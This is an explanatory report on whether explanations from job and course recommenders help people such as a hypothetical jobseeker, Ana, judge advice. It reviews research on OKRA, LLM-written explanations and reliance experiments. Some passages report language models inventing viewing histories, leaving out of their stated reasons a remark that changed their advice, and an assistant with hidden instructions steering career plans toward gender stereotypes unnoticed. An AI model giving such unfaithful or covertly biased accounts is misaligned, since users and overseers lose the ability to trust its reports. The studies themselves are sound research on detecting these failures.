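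In its last step, OKRA calculates one score for the candidate and one for the company, each between −100 and 100, and combines them with the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b). If the two scores are 80 and 20, the result is 32, whereas the ordinary average would be 50. Schellingerhout and colleagues chose this formula because they saw no use in recommending a job that someone would love but has almost no chance of getting. The formula works properly only when both scores are positive, since 50 and −40 would give −400. An explanation for Ana should therefore show the two scores separately.

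She should also be careful with the candidate's score. OKRA learned it from records of how far earlier candidates got, from rejection to a successful hire, so it does not measure how much she would want the job, although it sounds as if it does. The agency's data do not include whether the people hired were happy in their jobs.

Schellingerhout and colleagues compared the models by nDCG, which measures how well a ranking agrees with the ideal order and gives most weight to the top places. A perfect ranking scores 1. These are the results for the first ten places:

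| Model | Uses | Agency | Zhaopin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | Nothing | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| TF-IDF | Text | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| conSultantBERT, a language model for recruitment | Text | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| e5, a general language model | Text | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| GraphTransformer | Graph and text | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| OKRA without the two directions | Graph and text | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| OKRA | Graph and text | 0.77 | 0.85 |

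OKRA performed best on both data sets. On the agency's data, even the simpler graph models did much better than the language models, which were hardly better than counting words. Part of this advantage comes from extra information in the agency's tables, which the text-only models could not use. On Zhaopin's data, both simpler graph models did worse than the language models, and one was worse than a random order. A graph therefore doesn't guarantee better recommendations, and treating candidate and company separately seems to have made much of the difference.

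These results concern OKRA's rankings. Schellingerhout and colleagues call OKRA "explainable in principle" and acknowledge that candidates, recruiters and employers had not evaluated its explanations. A good ranking does not show that people would understand OKRA's arguments for and against a match, or that removing an argument for the match would lower the score.

Because of hardware limits, OKRA used only the first 96 tokens of each text, which is fewer than 100 words. If Ana mentions her father at the end of her CV, OKRA will not take her caring experience into account unless the agency has also recorded it in a table. An explanation that listed the items that counted would not show her that most of her CV had played no part.

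The reasons given for any one match could also be accurate without revealing patterns across many recommendations. For example, about 66% of the agency's vacancies were outside the urban area, but only about 60% of the vacancies OKRA recommended were.

### When a language model writes the reasons

Lists of skills and graph paths are unpleasant to read, so developers increasingly use a language model to turn them into prose. Another model has already chosen the option, and someone can compare the prose with the skills or paths it was based on. A chatbot that gives advice and then justifies it is harder to check, because there is no separate record of what produced the advice.

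Wardatzky and colleagues tested how a language model explains another system's film recommendations. They gave it different combinations of information, such as the path the recommender had used and the films the user had watched. When the model received both, it wrote about the path and ignored the other films in the user's history. When it received neither, it made up a viewing history or a favourite genre. Two other language models did the same.

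They then showed some of the explanations to 216 people, who imagined that they had watched three films from a user's history and rated the explanations from 1 to 5. The highest average, 3.63, went to explanations written without any information about the user's taste or the recommender's path. The lowest, 3.12, went to explanations based on the actual path.

The path explanations were only about a sentence long, and people generally gave longer texts higher ratings, so the participants may not have preferred the invented content itself. They also had no viewing history of their own to compare with the text. Ana would notice if an explanation mentioned a nursing job she never had, but she would be much less likely to notice an invented account of how the software had compared her with the course.

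### Vague words and unfamiliar facts

A language model can get every fact right and still fail to convey how much each one counted. Schellingerhout found that readers easily miss a large difference between two weights when it is described in words. Ana might read that her caring experience was "important" and her record-keeping "somewhat important", and not realise that the first had counted more than three times as much as the second.

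People in Schellingerhout's studies found exact figures complicated and overwhelming, so printing the weights is not an easy solution. He planned to train a language model on explanations that people had checked for clarity. A simpler option is to fix the wording in advance. Mentec and colleagues choose the adjective in each sentence based on how similar the skills are, so "close" can mean the same thing every time. The software could also write "counted about three times as much as", which is easy to notice and understand.

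Schellingerhout's participants were also confused when an explanation mentioned stored data that was not in the CV, and wondered where it came from. He concluded that explanations should stay close to the CV and the vacancy. For Ana, though, an unfamiliar fact may be the most useful part, because it could be a mistake in her record. It would be better to keep such facts and say where each one came from.

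### True reasons that do not suit the person

Suppose the software tells Ana that the care course is a good choice because "care homes offer plenty of well-paid night shifts". The statement about night shifts may be true, but it is a reason for her not to take the course.

*Beyond Factual Correctness* (Wang, 2026) calls such explanations preference-inconsistent. In the paper's example, a system recommends a prison drama to someone who likes warm, comforting films. The film has a hopeful side, but the explanation praises its realistic portrayal of suffering.

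To measure the problem, he extracts the features that an explanation mentions and compares them with what the person has praised in earlier reviews. A feature passes if the person has praised it before, or if its vector is similar enough to the average vector of the things they have praised. He tested several systems on books, films and television, and businesses reviewed on Yelp. The table shows the average share of features that were false or failed this test. G-Refer is an existing system that takes its evidence from a knowledge graph, and PURE is Wang's own:

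| | G-Refer: false | G-Refer: failed preference test | PURE: false | PURE: failed preference test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 11.2% | 45.5% | 9.8% | 16.8% |
| Films and television | 9.5% | 31.5% | 8.2% | 14.5% |
| Yelp | 18.6% | 55.2% | 7.3% | 12.1% |

G-Refer made fairly few factual mistakes, but about a third to more than half of the features it gave as reasons had no support in what the person liked. PURE reduces the number of unsupported reasons by choosing the evidence before the language model starts writing. It looks for paths that fit the person's interests and avoids very general ones, such as paths through a popular genre.

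The test is strict, since a feature can fail only because it is new to the person. It also resembles the criteria by which PURE selects its evidence, which gives PURE an advantage. But Wang asked 15 graduate students to compare 450 pairs of explanations, and their choice of the explanation better suited to the user matched his measure in 74.5% to 84.2% of cases, depending on the data set.

His solution needs changes before it is used for careers. PURE leaves out facts that do not appeal to the person. That does little harm when the choice is a film, but Ana could read about helping people, learn nothing about night shifts, and find the explanation very convincing. A retraining service should keep such facts and present them as arguments against the course. The service also has no reviews from which to infer her preferences. Her CV shows what she has done, which may be what she wants to get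 away from, so the service would have to ask her what she wants.

### Reasons that leave out what counted

The most serious failure is a sensible explanation that omits something that influenced the advice. For example, the chatbots in Cahyono and Subramanian's study could change their advice after a remark about what experts think, then justify the new advice without mentioning the remark.

Such cases are impossible to recognise from the explanation alone, so a test needs at least two runs. A researcher changes one detail, checks whether the advice changes, and then looks for that detail in the stated reasons. If the advice changes but the reasons omit the detail, the explanation has left out something that mattered. If the reasons include it, that is encouraging but doesn't prove the explanation is accurate, because the model might have included the detail even if it had no effect on the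 advice.

In a recent related experiment, Wardatzky and colleagues knew that some of a language model's explanations could not be faithful, because they had not given the model any information about how the recommender worked. People liked these explanations. The experiment did not measure how often a chatbot misreports the reasons for its own advice, which someone who asks a chatbot about changing careers would need to know.

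Two other studies from 2026 concern influences on study and career advice that a good explanation could easily leave out. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for the five best options in questions about studying, careers, investment and start-ups. None of the questions mentioned AI, but 75% of the lists included it, usually in first place. It appeared in nearly every list of subjects to study and in 61% of the career lists.

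That does not prove a bias, since AI may be a good field to enter and nobody knows how often it should appear. The questions also asked what was "best" or "most promising" at the moment, which may favour AI. Trabelsi and colleagues therefore compared the models' estimates with official American figures. The models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched jobs outside AI. In a further test, the researchers changed the job title but kept the occupation, place, industry and other details the same. An AI title raised the estimated salary by 10.2% on average, although the AI jobs in these pairs actually paid only 2.7% more. The models also overestimated the number of degrees and certificates awarded by AI programmes by about 28% more than for similar computing programmes.

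The title test shows that the title itself changed the estimate, which is half of what a test of faithfulness requires. It doesn't show whether the models' explanations would have mentioned this, because Trabelsi and colleagues told them not to explain their recommendations, and the salary estimates were just numbers. A chatbot could recommend an AI course to Ana and give the reason that "AI jobs are well paid". That would be true, but it wouldn't reveal that the model had overestimated the salary.

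In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) studied how gender bias can pass from a language model into career plans that people write themselves. They asked 123 students to read a short biography of a fictional graduate, then write and justify a career plan. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in the name and pronouns. Some students worked without AI, some with a neutral assistant, and some with an assistant that had hidden instructions to suggest stereotypically male jobs for men and stereotypically female jobs for women.

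| | No AI | Neutral assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans that chose a job stereotypical for the person's gender | 45% | 39% | 71% |
| Sentences describing a woman as independent or achieving | 63% | 64% | 48% |
| Sentences describing a man as independent or achieving | 75% | 68% | 72% |

The biased assistant mainly affected the plans for women. Students chose a job done mostly by women in 15% of these plans when they used the neutral assistant and in 70% when they used the biased one. None of the students who used the biased assistant reported noticing anything unusual, and they rated its influence on their recommendation slightly lower than the other group rated the neutral assistant's.

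Hossain and colleagues introduced this bias deliberately, so their experiment doesn't measure how common it is in ordinary chatbots. Students who used the neutral assistant showed no significant difference in how they described men and women, though around 60% of the plans for either gender involved a job done mostly by men. The students were also writing about an invented person and might take more care with their own future.

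The study is relevant to explanations because the biography contained enough material to justify either kind of career. In the researchers' illustration, the plan for a man emphasises the experiences that show initiative, while the plan for a woman with the same history leaves them out and emphasises helping others. Both plans give true facts as reasons, so someone who read only one could not tell that the person's gender had affected which facts it included.

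Ana could face a version of this problem. The explanation that she should consider care work because she looked after her father is reasonable, but she has also kept stock records for years. To check whether her gender affected the recommendation, the service could submit the same CV under a man's name, preferably many times and with many CVs, because a chatbot's answers can vary by chance.

### Can language models grade explanations?

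Asking people to judge every possible explanation is slow and expensive, so some developers use language models as judges. Wardatzky and colleagues tested this approach on their film explanations. They had 14 models rate statements such as "I am satisfied with the explanation" and "The explanation would help me to identify when the recommendations are wrong", then compared the results with the ratings of the 216 people.

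Both the models and the people rated the short explanations based on the actual path lowest of the five types. People gave the highest ratings to the type written without any information about the user or the recommender, while the models gave slightly higher ratings to the type based on the user's viewing history than to any other. The differences among the top four were small for both.

For individual explanations, agreement with the human ranking was moderate at best. Grok 4.1 Fast came closest, with a Kendall's τ of 0.41, where 1 means two rankings are the same, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they are opposite. Larger models generally came closer than small ones, and Wardatzky and colleagues recommend models with at least 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. But human ratings are an uncertain standard, because the participants agreed with one another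 even less than the models did.

The models also gave different ratings of whether the same film was a good choice for the same user, depending on the explanation. DeepSeek's average rating ranged from 1.33 for one type of explanation to 3.11 for another. A service that used such a model to check Ana's course recommendation might therefore measure how persuasive the explanation was instead of how well the course suited her.

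These results support using a large language model to narrow down a long list of drafts before people test the best ones, but not to decide whether an explanation is true. Wardatzky and colleagues found that neither people nor models reliably detected invented content, and recommended checking the facts separately. On average, people gave their highest ratings to the statement that the explanations would help them notice wrong recommendations, even though four of the five types of explanation contained no information about how the recommender had chosen the film.

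## When does an explanation help people tell good advice from bad?

People are poor judges of whether an explanation would help them notice wrong advice, so researchers watch what they do with the advice instead of asking them. This requires tasks with a known right answer, such as pricing a used car or checking a news claim. These tasks are not much like choosing a career, but they do show how explanations change people's behaviour, and some of that probably applies to Ana and her caseworker.

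### Counting good and bad changes of mind

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, used the most common design. They asked 46 people to decide from a list of symptoms whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The participants first answered alone, then saw the software's advice, then gave a final answer. The first answer shows what someone would have said without help. If it already agrees with the advice, the case says nothing about reliance, because the person might have ignored the software completely. The informative cases are those where one of the two is right and the other wrong:

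| First answer | Advice | Person keeps the first answer | Person switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after right advice. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first answers that people keep despite wrong advice. Someone who always switched to right answers and never to wrong ones would score 1 on both.

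Suppose Ana's employment service tests an explanation on old files. Caseworkers read the records of 100 past trainees and predict who finished the course. In 40 cases, their first prediction is wrong and the software is right. In 20, they are right and the software is wrong. In the other 40, they agree with the software. One group then sees only the software's prediction, while another, which made the same first predictions, also sees an explanation. (All the figures are invented.)

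| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers corrected | 28 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| RAIR | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Right first answers kept | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| RSR | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Right final answers | 40 of 60 | 42 of 60 |

The explanation leads caseworkers to change a wrong answer to a right one in six more cases and a right answer to a wrong one in four more, so they get two more cases right overall. A service that counted only right answers would consider this a success, even though its caseworkers had become worse at resisting bad advice.

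The gain also depends on how often the software is right. If it were right in only 20 of the 60 disagreements, the same RAIR and RSR values as before would give 38 right answers without the explanation and 33 with it, so the explanation would do harm.

Separate measures also let the service decide which mistake matters more. If a caseworker wrongly accepts a prediction that Ana will finish the course, she may lose most of a year. If he wrongly rejects it, she may miss a good opportunity. A single accuracy figure counts these mistakes equally, even though one may harm her more than the other.

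A drawback of the design is that having to give a first answer makes people think about the case. Most users of a recommender see the advice before they have formed a view, so they may follow it more readily than people do in these experiments.

### Do explanations improve judgement or just raise agreement?

Studies before 2025 often found that explanations made people agree with advice more. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) asked 175 adults to tell similar animals apart and to judge which of two crowds was larger. Short videos gave them four kinds of information about the software: how it was built, what data it had learned from, how well it performed, and details of the particular prediction. All four made people follow the software's recommendations more, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. People followed wrong recommendations even on questions that most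 of them could answer correctly alone.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a real case of the trade-off shown in the caseworkers' example. RAIR was higher when explanations included examples than when they only listed influential features, but RSR was lower with examples than with no explanation. Both estimates were very imprecise; the fall in RSR, for instance, could have been anywhere between 1% and 25%.

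Language models can now write far more fluent reasons than the software in those older studies could. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested such reasons on 240 people who had experience of buying or assessing used cars. Each person looked at 16 listings from a German website, with photographs and technical details, and judged whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had decided the right answers beforehand. GPT-5.1 gave advice on every listing, and the researchers chose the listings so that 75% of the advice was right. Half the participants also got a short written explanation of the advice.

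| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

People accepted more right advice, and the rise in the first row is statistically significant. The fall in the second row is small enough to be chance, so they rejected about as much wrong advice as before. Mishra and colleagues warn against reading these results as good news. If the explanations had helped people tell right advice from wrong, acceptance should have risen more for right advice than for wrong, but the researchers could not detect such a difference. Accuracy rose mainly because people agreed more often with software that was usually right.

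The experiment cannot rule out a small improvement in judgement. Only a quarter of the advice was wrong, so the second row is based on fewer cases than the first. Participants also saw the advice before giving an answer of their own, so the figures include many cases where they would have agreed with it anyway.

The most successful group in the experiment gave the right answer 66.9% of the time, less than the 75% they would have achieved by accepting all the advice. Across all groups, people rejected right advice more than twice as often as wrong advice. If only the number of right answers matters, under-reliance was therefore the bigger problem. But accepting everything doesn't involve telling good advice from bad, and it would be a poor policy with less accurate software.

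Mishra and colleagues also tested whether breaking the advice into parts helps. Some participants saw GPT-5.1's overall verdict along with two partial verdicts, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the technical details. This raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% but cut rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%, and this time both changes were significant. The whole effect came from listings where the partial verdicts agreed. On those listings, rejection of wrong advice fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the partial verdicts conflicted, participants behaved much as they did when shown only the overall verdict.

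The agreement should not have reassured anyone, because the researchers had arranged for the advice to be right 75% of the time whether or not the partial verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. Ana's caseworker could be misled in the same way if the score from her table, the match from her CV and a chatbot's summary all favoured the care course. If all three relied on the same incomplete record, their agreement would not be independent confirmation. In a real system, however, disagreement between the partial verdicts might well be a sign of error. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing them only when they conflict, and telling people what the conflict means for reliability.

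Making the reasons more persuasive does not seem to help either. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive a language model's explanations were and found no meaningful gain in average accuracy. People relied on the software more, but their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. They also took longer to decide.

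### What the reviews found

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. This correlation cannot show whether the trust was deserved. Someone who trusts a system more will probably follow more of its advice, including the bad advice.

Reviews of performance are less encouraging, and they are easy to misread because they make different comparisons. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, notes that some studies report better decisions with explanations, while others find little effect or even harm. His own meta-analysis, with 4,589 participants, compares people who had explained AI support with people who had no support, so any gain includes the benefit of the advice itself. Measuring what the explanation adds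 requires comparing the same advice with and without an explanation. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues made this comparison and, according to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found that explanations often added nothing to performance beyond the prediction.

A third comparison sets the person and the software together against whichever of them does better alone. Mishra and colleagues report that the combination did worse on average in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments. People may still do better with the software than without it, but they often fail to combine their own knowledge with the software's, which is what an explanation should help them do. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) starts from the same meta-analysis and argues that researchers should study how people learn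 while they work with AI. The participants in the car study never found out whether they had been right, so they could not learn when to doubt the advice. Ana's caseworker is in much the same position unless the service tells him what became of the people he advised.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for experiments published since 2018 and found only 22 that measured appropriate reliance objectively. They classed the effect of the interventions, not all of which were explanations, as positive in seven studies, negative in five and absent or not explicit in six. They also found that researchers define and measure appropriate reliance in different ways, which makes results hard to compare. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so there is little evidence here about experienced caseworkers.

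Another review, *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice?* (2026), argues that most experiments do not reproduce realistic decisions. A participant who misprices a stranger's car, for example, loses nothing. Ana has more reason to read carefully, but also more reason to want reassurance, and it is hard to guess which would affect her more. Two experiments come closer to her situation. One gave people shuffled explanations for job recommendations, and the other was conducted in an employment service.

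The average result may also hide differences between tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measures the separate effects of a prediction and its explanation by showing them at different stages, and concludes that different tasks need different kinds of support. It would be more useful to know which explanations work for which tasks than whether explanations work in general.

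### Explanations that make checking cheap

In 2024, Fok and Weld proposed that an explanation improves judgement only if it makes the advice easier to check, after finding that explanations rarely helped people and AI together outperform either alone. In Mishra and colleagues' summary, transparency is most useful when people can use it to confirm or reject an answer.

Suppose the software recommends the care course to Ana with the explanation "your experience counted strongly in its favour". She has no way to check that. If the explanation is instead "your record shows a driving licence, which local home-care employers require", she can check the licence from memory and the employers' requirement by looking at a few job advertisements. If the explanation also links to the advertisements, checking takes her a minute.

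The theory would explain the results for used cars. The explanations described how GPT-5.1 reached its verdict but added no evidence about the car, whose photographs and technical details people could already see. Explanations can even distract people from such evidence. Mishra and colleagues cite work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which people who could see how a model reached its prediction were sometimes less likely to notice large errors, because they concentrated on the model instead of the case.

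Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied what people do when they can easily look at the evidence. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. Each claim came with a language model's verdict of true or false and its level of certainty. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict, and then chose either to use the verdict or to ask for more research. One group got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain, and the third got only a sentence repeating the verdict and the certainty.

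| | Verdict repeated | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Average rating of the explanation's usefulness, 1 to 7 | 4.70 | 5.12 | 4.98 |

The differences in using the verdict were not statistically significant, but people who had a written explanation were much less likely to read all the evidence behind it. Warren and colleagues suggest that the explanation, alone or with one document, often gave people enough information. That may be true for a short claim about windmills, but if Ana read only a summary of the care course, she might miss the words "work nights".

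People said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information, and only three of the 208 never opened any. In earlier studies that gave people links to outside websites, only 10% to 28% clicked them. Those studies differed in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that a small amount of effort puts many people off. An employment service should therefore put the course timetable and Ana's record next to the recommendation, not behind a link to another site.

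This supports one part of the theory, that people check more when checking is easy, but it does not show that they judge better as a result. Every group could open the evidence with one click, so the experiment cannot show how well people would have done without it. Participants still used about 36% of the wrong verdicts.

The model's certainty probably misled some participants. People used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones, but the researchers had balanced the claims so that confident verdicts were no more likely to be right. People also judged the evidence by its appearance. The documents did not name their sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign of reliability.

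Evidence is also of little use to someone who cannot interpret it. Judging from a photograph whether €9,000 is too much for a car takes some knowledge of the market. In the car study, people who knew more about cars were more likely to reject wrong advice. Ana can check her own record, but even if the service gives her all its data, she cannot check the link between looking after a parent and doing well on the course.

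People need little outside knowledge to notice when an explanation contradicts itself. Mishra and colleagues mention a study in which inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance specifically on wrong answers. Some of Warren and colleagues' participants said they had spotted errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanation, or had noticed that the explanation did not match the evidence. If the software told Ana that the care course suited someone who wanted regular daytime hours, and then praised its night shifts, she could see the problem without a second opinion. But a fluent language model may hide such contradictions, making the advice sound better and the error harder to find.

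### Thinking before seeing the advice

If explanations don't make people check a system's advice, the system could make them think before accepting it. The best-known experiment, by Buçinca and colleagues in 2021, used what they called cognitive forcing, which interrupts the habit of accepting an answer. In one version, as Warren and colleagues describe it, people have to make their own prediction before they can see the software's. This reduced over-reliance but required more effort, according to Mishra and colleagues.

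Later work has tried to make people think without making the task more tiresome. In 2023, Miller proposed that software should give the evidence for and against each option instead of recommending a single answer. Ana would see the evidence for and against care work, bus driving and bookkeeping, and would have to weigh it herself. This suits a choice that depends on her values, but it leaves her with more work, and she may have come to the service because she did not know how to choose. The 2026 review of reliance experiments likewise found that people's engagement affects how they rely on advice and that it has drawbacks.

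Besides taking effort, committing to an answer may make people cling to it. Von Felten and colleagues expected people to avoid some changes of mind simply because changing takes effort. A caseworker who has written "bookkeeping" on Ana's form might therefore reject good advice that he would have accepted before writing it. The two-step design can measure this as a fall in RAIR, so a service that introduced such prompts should check for a fall in RAIR as well as a rise in RSR.

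The answers people give before seeing a system's advice may also stop being independent of it. Von Felten and colleagues tested software that had learned from data with too many dengue cases, and found that it disrupted people's ability to judge when to rely on it. They also noticed that repeated use could influence the answers people gave before seeing its advice. If a course recommender has learned from records in which most women went into care work, a caseworker who uses it every day might start to think of care work first when advising a woman. Asking for the caseworker's opinion before showing the ranking would then be a weaker safeguard.

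Another way to limit the downsides is to intervene only when necessary. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesises that supporting explanations work best when a person's trust is low. They should then stop people from rejecting some good advice, while those people are still sceptical enough to read the explanations critically. This makes sense for a task with a right answer, where a researcher can check whether low trust leads people to reject good advice. The service would have to be more careful with Ana, because she may distrust the recommendation for the good reason that it is wrong for her. An explanation supporting it could then persuade her to accept bad advice.

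Before the software shows her anything, Ana could write down what she wants from a job and what she would refuse. This may be more useful than starting by writing down a course. The list would take a few minutes and give her something to compare the recommendation with, without committing her to an option.

### What if there is no right answer?

RAIR and RSR cannot show whether Ana should become a care assistant. The laboratory percentages do not apply to choices like hers, but the warning that an explanation can raise acceptance without improving judgement still does.

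Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied a kind of advice that has no answer key. They first gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values. Each person then read eight everyday dilemmas, including whether to take a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics and whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. The researchers used the questionnaire to work out which option each person's values favoured, and asked people which adviser they would want to consult about a similar decision:

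| The adviser recommended | The adviser's reasons appealed to | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| The option the person's values did not favour | The person's own values | 40% |
| The option the person's values favoured | The person's own values | 31% |
| The option the person's values favoured | The competing value | 29% |

People most often chose the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. Such an adviser might tell someone who cares most about family to take a promotion because the money would help their children. Park and colleagues suggest that people asking for advice may want to consider alternatives, as long as the reasons relate to something they care about.

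This suggests that people don't only want to hear their own opinion. But the participants chose an adviser for a hypothetical decision, and nobody measured whether they followed its advice, thought harder or made a better choice. The questionnaire also predicts only roughly what someone would decide, so some participants may have chosen an adviser that agreed with them. The preference was stronger in dilemmas that set concern for others against personal success than in those that set freedom against security or convention, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency.

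The preference did not last when the advisers' role changed. Participants next considered new tasks without seeing what the advisers would say, and their choices shifted towards the adviser that shared both their values and their favoured decision, although no adviser was clearly ahead. The share who refused to use any adviser rose from 12% when it would only be consulted to 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act for them. Someone who wants to hear an AI's opinion therefore does not necessarily want it to decide, but the tasks also differed in other ways, so greater autonomy may not be the only reason for the increase.

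To build the advisers, the researchers had a language model write arguments from the same value for both options, and independent readers could usually tell which value each argument appealed to. A language model can therefore easily produce reasons that match a person's values for almost any recommendation. Ana cares about her family, so a chatbot could tell her to train as a care assistant because she looked after her father so well, or to avoid the job because night shifts would keep her away from home. Either argument might persuade her without being evidence that the chatbot has found the right course.

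### Facts, preferences and consistency

Parts of the advice Ana gets have right answers, even though nobody can mark her final choice as right or wrong. An employment service could use those parts to test whether an explanation helps people notice bad advice.

It is easiest to test whether an explanation helps people notice factual mistakes. The service could prepare practice cases with deliberate mistakes, such as a missing driving licence or a course length of six months instead of ten, and count how many people notice them with and without an explanation. It should also count how often people object to correct facts. Otherwise, an explanation that made people suspicious of everything would look like a success. When the test covers personal facts, people should check their own records, since they can't know whether an invented jobseeker can drive.

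Preferences can be tested if people state them first. Suppose 200 volunteers say that they don't want to work nights. The service recommends a daytime course to half of them and one that leads to night work to the other half, and asks whether they would accept. It compares three versions of the recommendation, each with its own volunteers. (These figures are invented too.)

| | Accept the daytime course | Accept the night-work course | Difference |
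|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Warm description of the work | 82% | 74% | 8 points |
| List of working conditions | 72% | 30% | 42 points |

The warm description produces the most acceptances, but only the list makes people respond much differently to advice that conflicts with what they said they wanted. Accepting the night-work course may not be a mistake, because people can change their minds or decide that better pay makes up for the hours. The service should therefore ask those who accept whether they knew about the nights, since those who knew made a trade-off and the explanation failed only those who didn't. The service must also tell the volunteers afterwards which recommendations were part of the test, and it should not run the test on people who are about to enrol.

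A service can test both its software and its users for consistency. It can submit the same record twice, or change a detail that should make no difference, and see whether the ranking changes. It can also show people the same courses in a different order a week later. If many of them now prefer whichever course comes first, they are responding to its position more than to the reasons. A change of mind after talking to someone who does the job is different, because the person has learned something.

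Ana can do a simple version of this herself by asking the chatbot to make the best case for bookkeeping and comparing it with the case for care work. If both sound equally convincing, she should ignore the enthusiasm and look for facts that differ between the two jobs, such as hours, pay and the number of local vacancies.

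## How do explanations affect people choosing a job or a course?

Nobody can say afterwards whether someone chose the right job or course, the way an expert can say who was right about the price of a used car, so researchers have mostly asked people what they think of a recommendation and its explanation. A few have gone further. One team gave people reasons with the wrong weights to see whether that made a difference, and another recorded what tens of thousands of French jobseekers did with the vacancies they saw.

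### Do people notice when the reasons are wrong?

In *Creating Healthy Friction* (2024), Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev gave ten candidates, ten recruiters and ten company representatives a task like those in their job search or work. Candidates looked for the most interesting of five vacancies, company representatives for the most suitable person for a vacancy, and recruiters for the best match between a vacancy and several candidates. Each option came with explanations in the form of a text, a bar chart and a graph, the formats used in the researchers' earlier co-design study, and participants could switch any of them off.

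Everyone did the task twice, once with real explanations and once with random ones, in random order. The real explanations used a neural network's attention weights, which are meant to indicate how important each fact was. For the random ones, the researchers replaced these weights with random numbers that also added up to 1. A random explanation could therefore give a low weight to the work experience that had counted most and a high weight to something that had hardly counted.

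| Average for all 30 people | Random weights | Real weights |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the choice, 0 to 3 | 1.33 | 1.03 |
| Time taken, in seconds | 366 | 330 |
| Transparency, 1 to 10 | 7.12 | 7.43 |
| Usefulness, 1 to 10 | 6.65 | 7.02 |
| Trust, 1 to 10 | 6.36 | 6.65 |

Schellingerhout and colleagues had expected people to choose faster and better with the real explanations and to rate the system more highly. People did choose slightly faster and rate the system slightly higher, but their choices were slightly worse. None of these differences was statistically significant in any of the three groups.

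Only seven of the 30 people changed their choice between the two rounds, so the whole difference in correctness comes from those seven. The others had usually decided based on what they knew about the work. Recruiters and company representatives, for example, most often picked the candidate whose experience resembled the vacancy. The real explanation gave that experience the most weight, while the random one gave it less than average. People read their own reason into both explanations and described the experience as the model's main argument each time.

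Many participants treated the text as a summary of the candidate or the vacancy. They picked out facts, such as relevant work experience, and weighed these themselves, regardless of how important they were to the model. If a text mentions Ana's eleven years in the warehouse and her two years of looking after her father, she might well decide for herself which matters more. That is reasonable, since the choice is hers, but she will not learn what the ranking was based on, so she may not notice if it depended on something irrelevant.

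### What the experiment could have missed

A difference that isn't statistically significant may still exist. Schellingerhout and colleagues tested each group of ten separately, and ratings varied so much that the test could reliably detect an increase in trust from real explanations only if it was more than 1.5 points out of ten. The test also treated the two rounds as if different people had taken part in each, so it lost the advantage of having everyone try both versions.

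Participants saw the same five options in both rounds. By the second, most had already decided and only looked for something that might change their minds, and some said they did not need to read the explanations again. That would hide any effect the explanations had on their choices. The researchers also compared times using only each person's first round and again found no significant difference, but this left ten measurements per group, divided between the two kinds of explanation.

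The random explanations were also quite good. They listed the same true facts as the real ones, and their text often differed only in a phrase such as "somewhat important" instead of "very important". The experiment had no version without explanations, so it provides some evidence about the value of correct weights but none about the value of having an explanation at all.

The answers counted as correct are also debatable. The data came from Zhaopin, a Chinese job site, and recorded how far each pairing of jobseeker and vacancy had progressed, from no contact to a successful match. The researchers treated the option that had progressed furthest as correct. A company may have rejected someone for reasons that do not appear in the data, so a participant could have had good reasons to prefer another option. Candidates were asked to choose the most interesting vacancy, but the data recorded progress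 towards a match rather than interest.

Finally, the candidates were choosing for an imaginary person with a CV written by ChatGPT, rather than for themselves. The instructions told them to ignore their own preferences and judge how relevant each vacancy was to the CV, which some found hard, especially those from unusual lines of work. The instruction makes sense for a study of matching, but it removes what Ana would care about most, such as whether she can face working nights. Using an imaginary person also removes her best chance of noticing an error, because she knows her own history and the participants had only just read someone else's.

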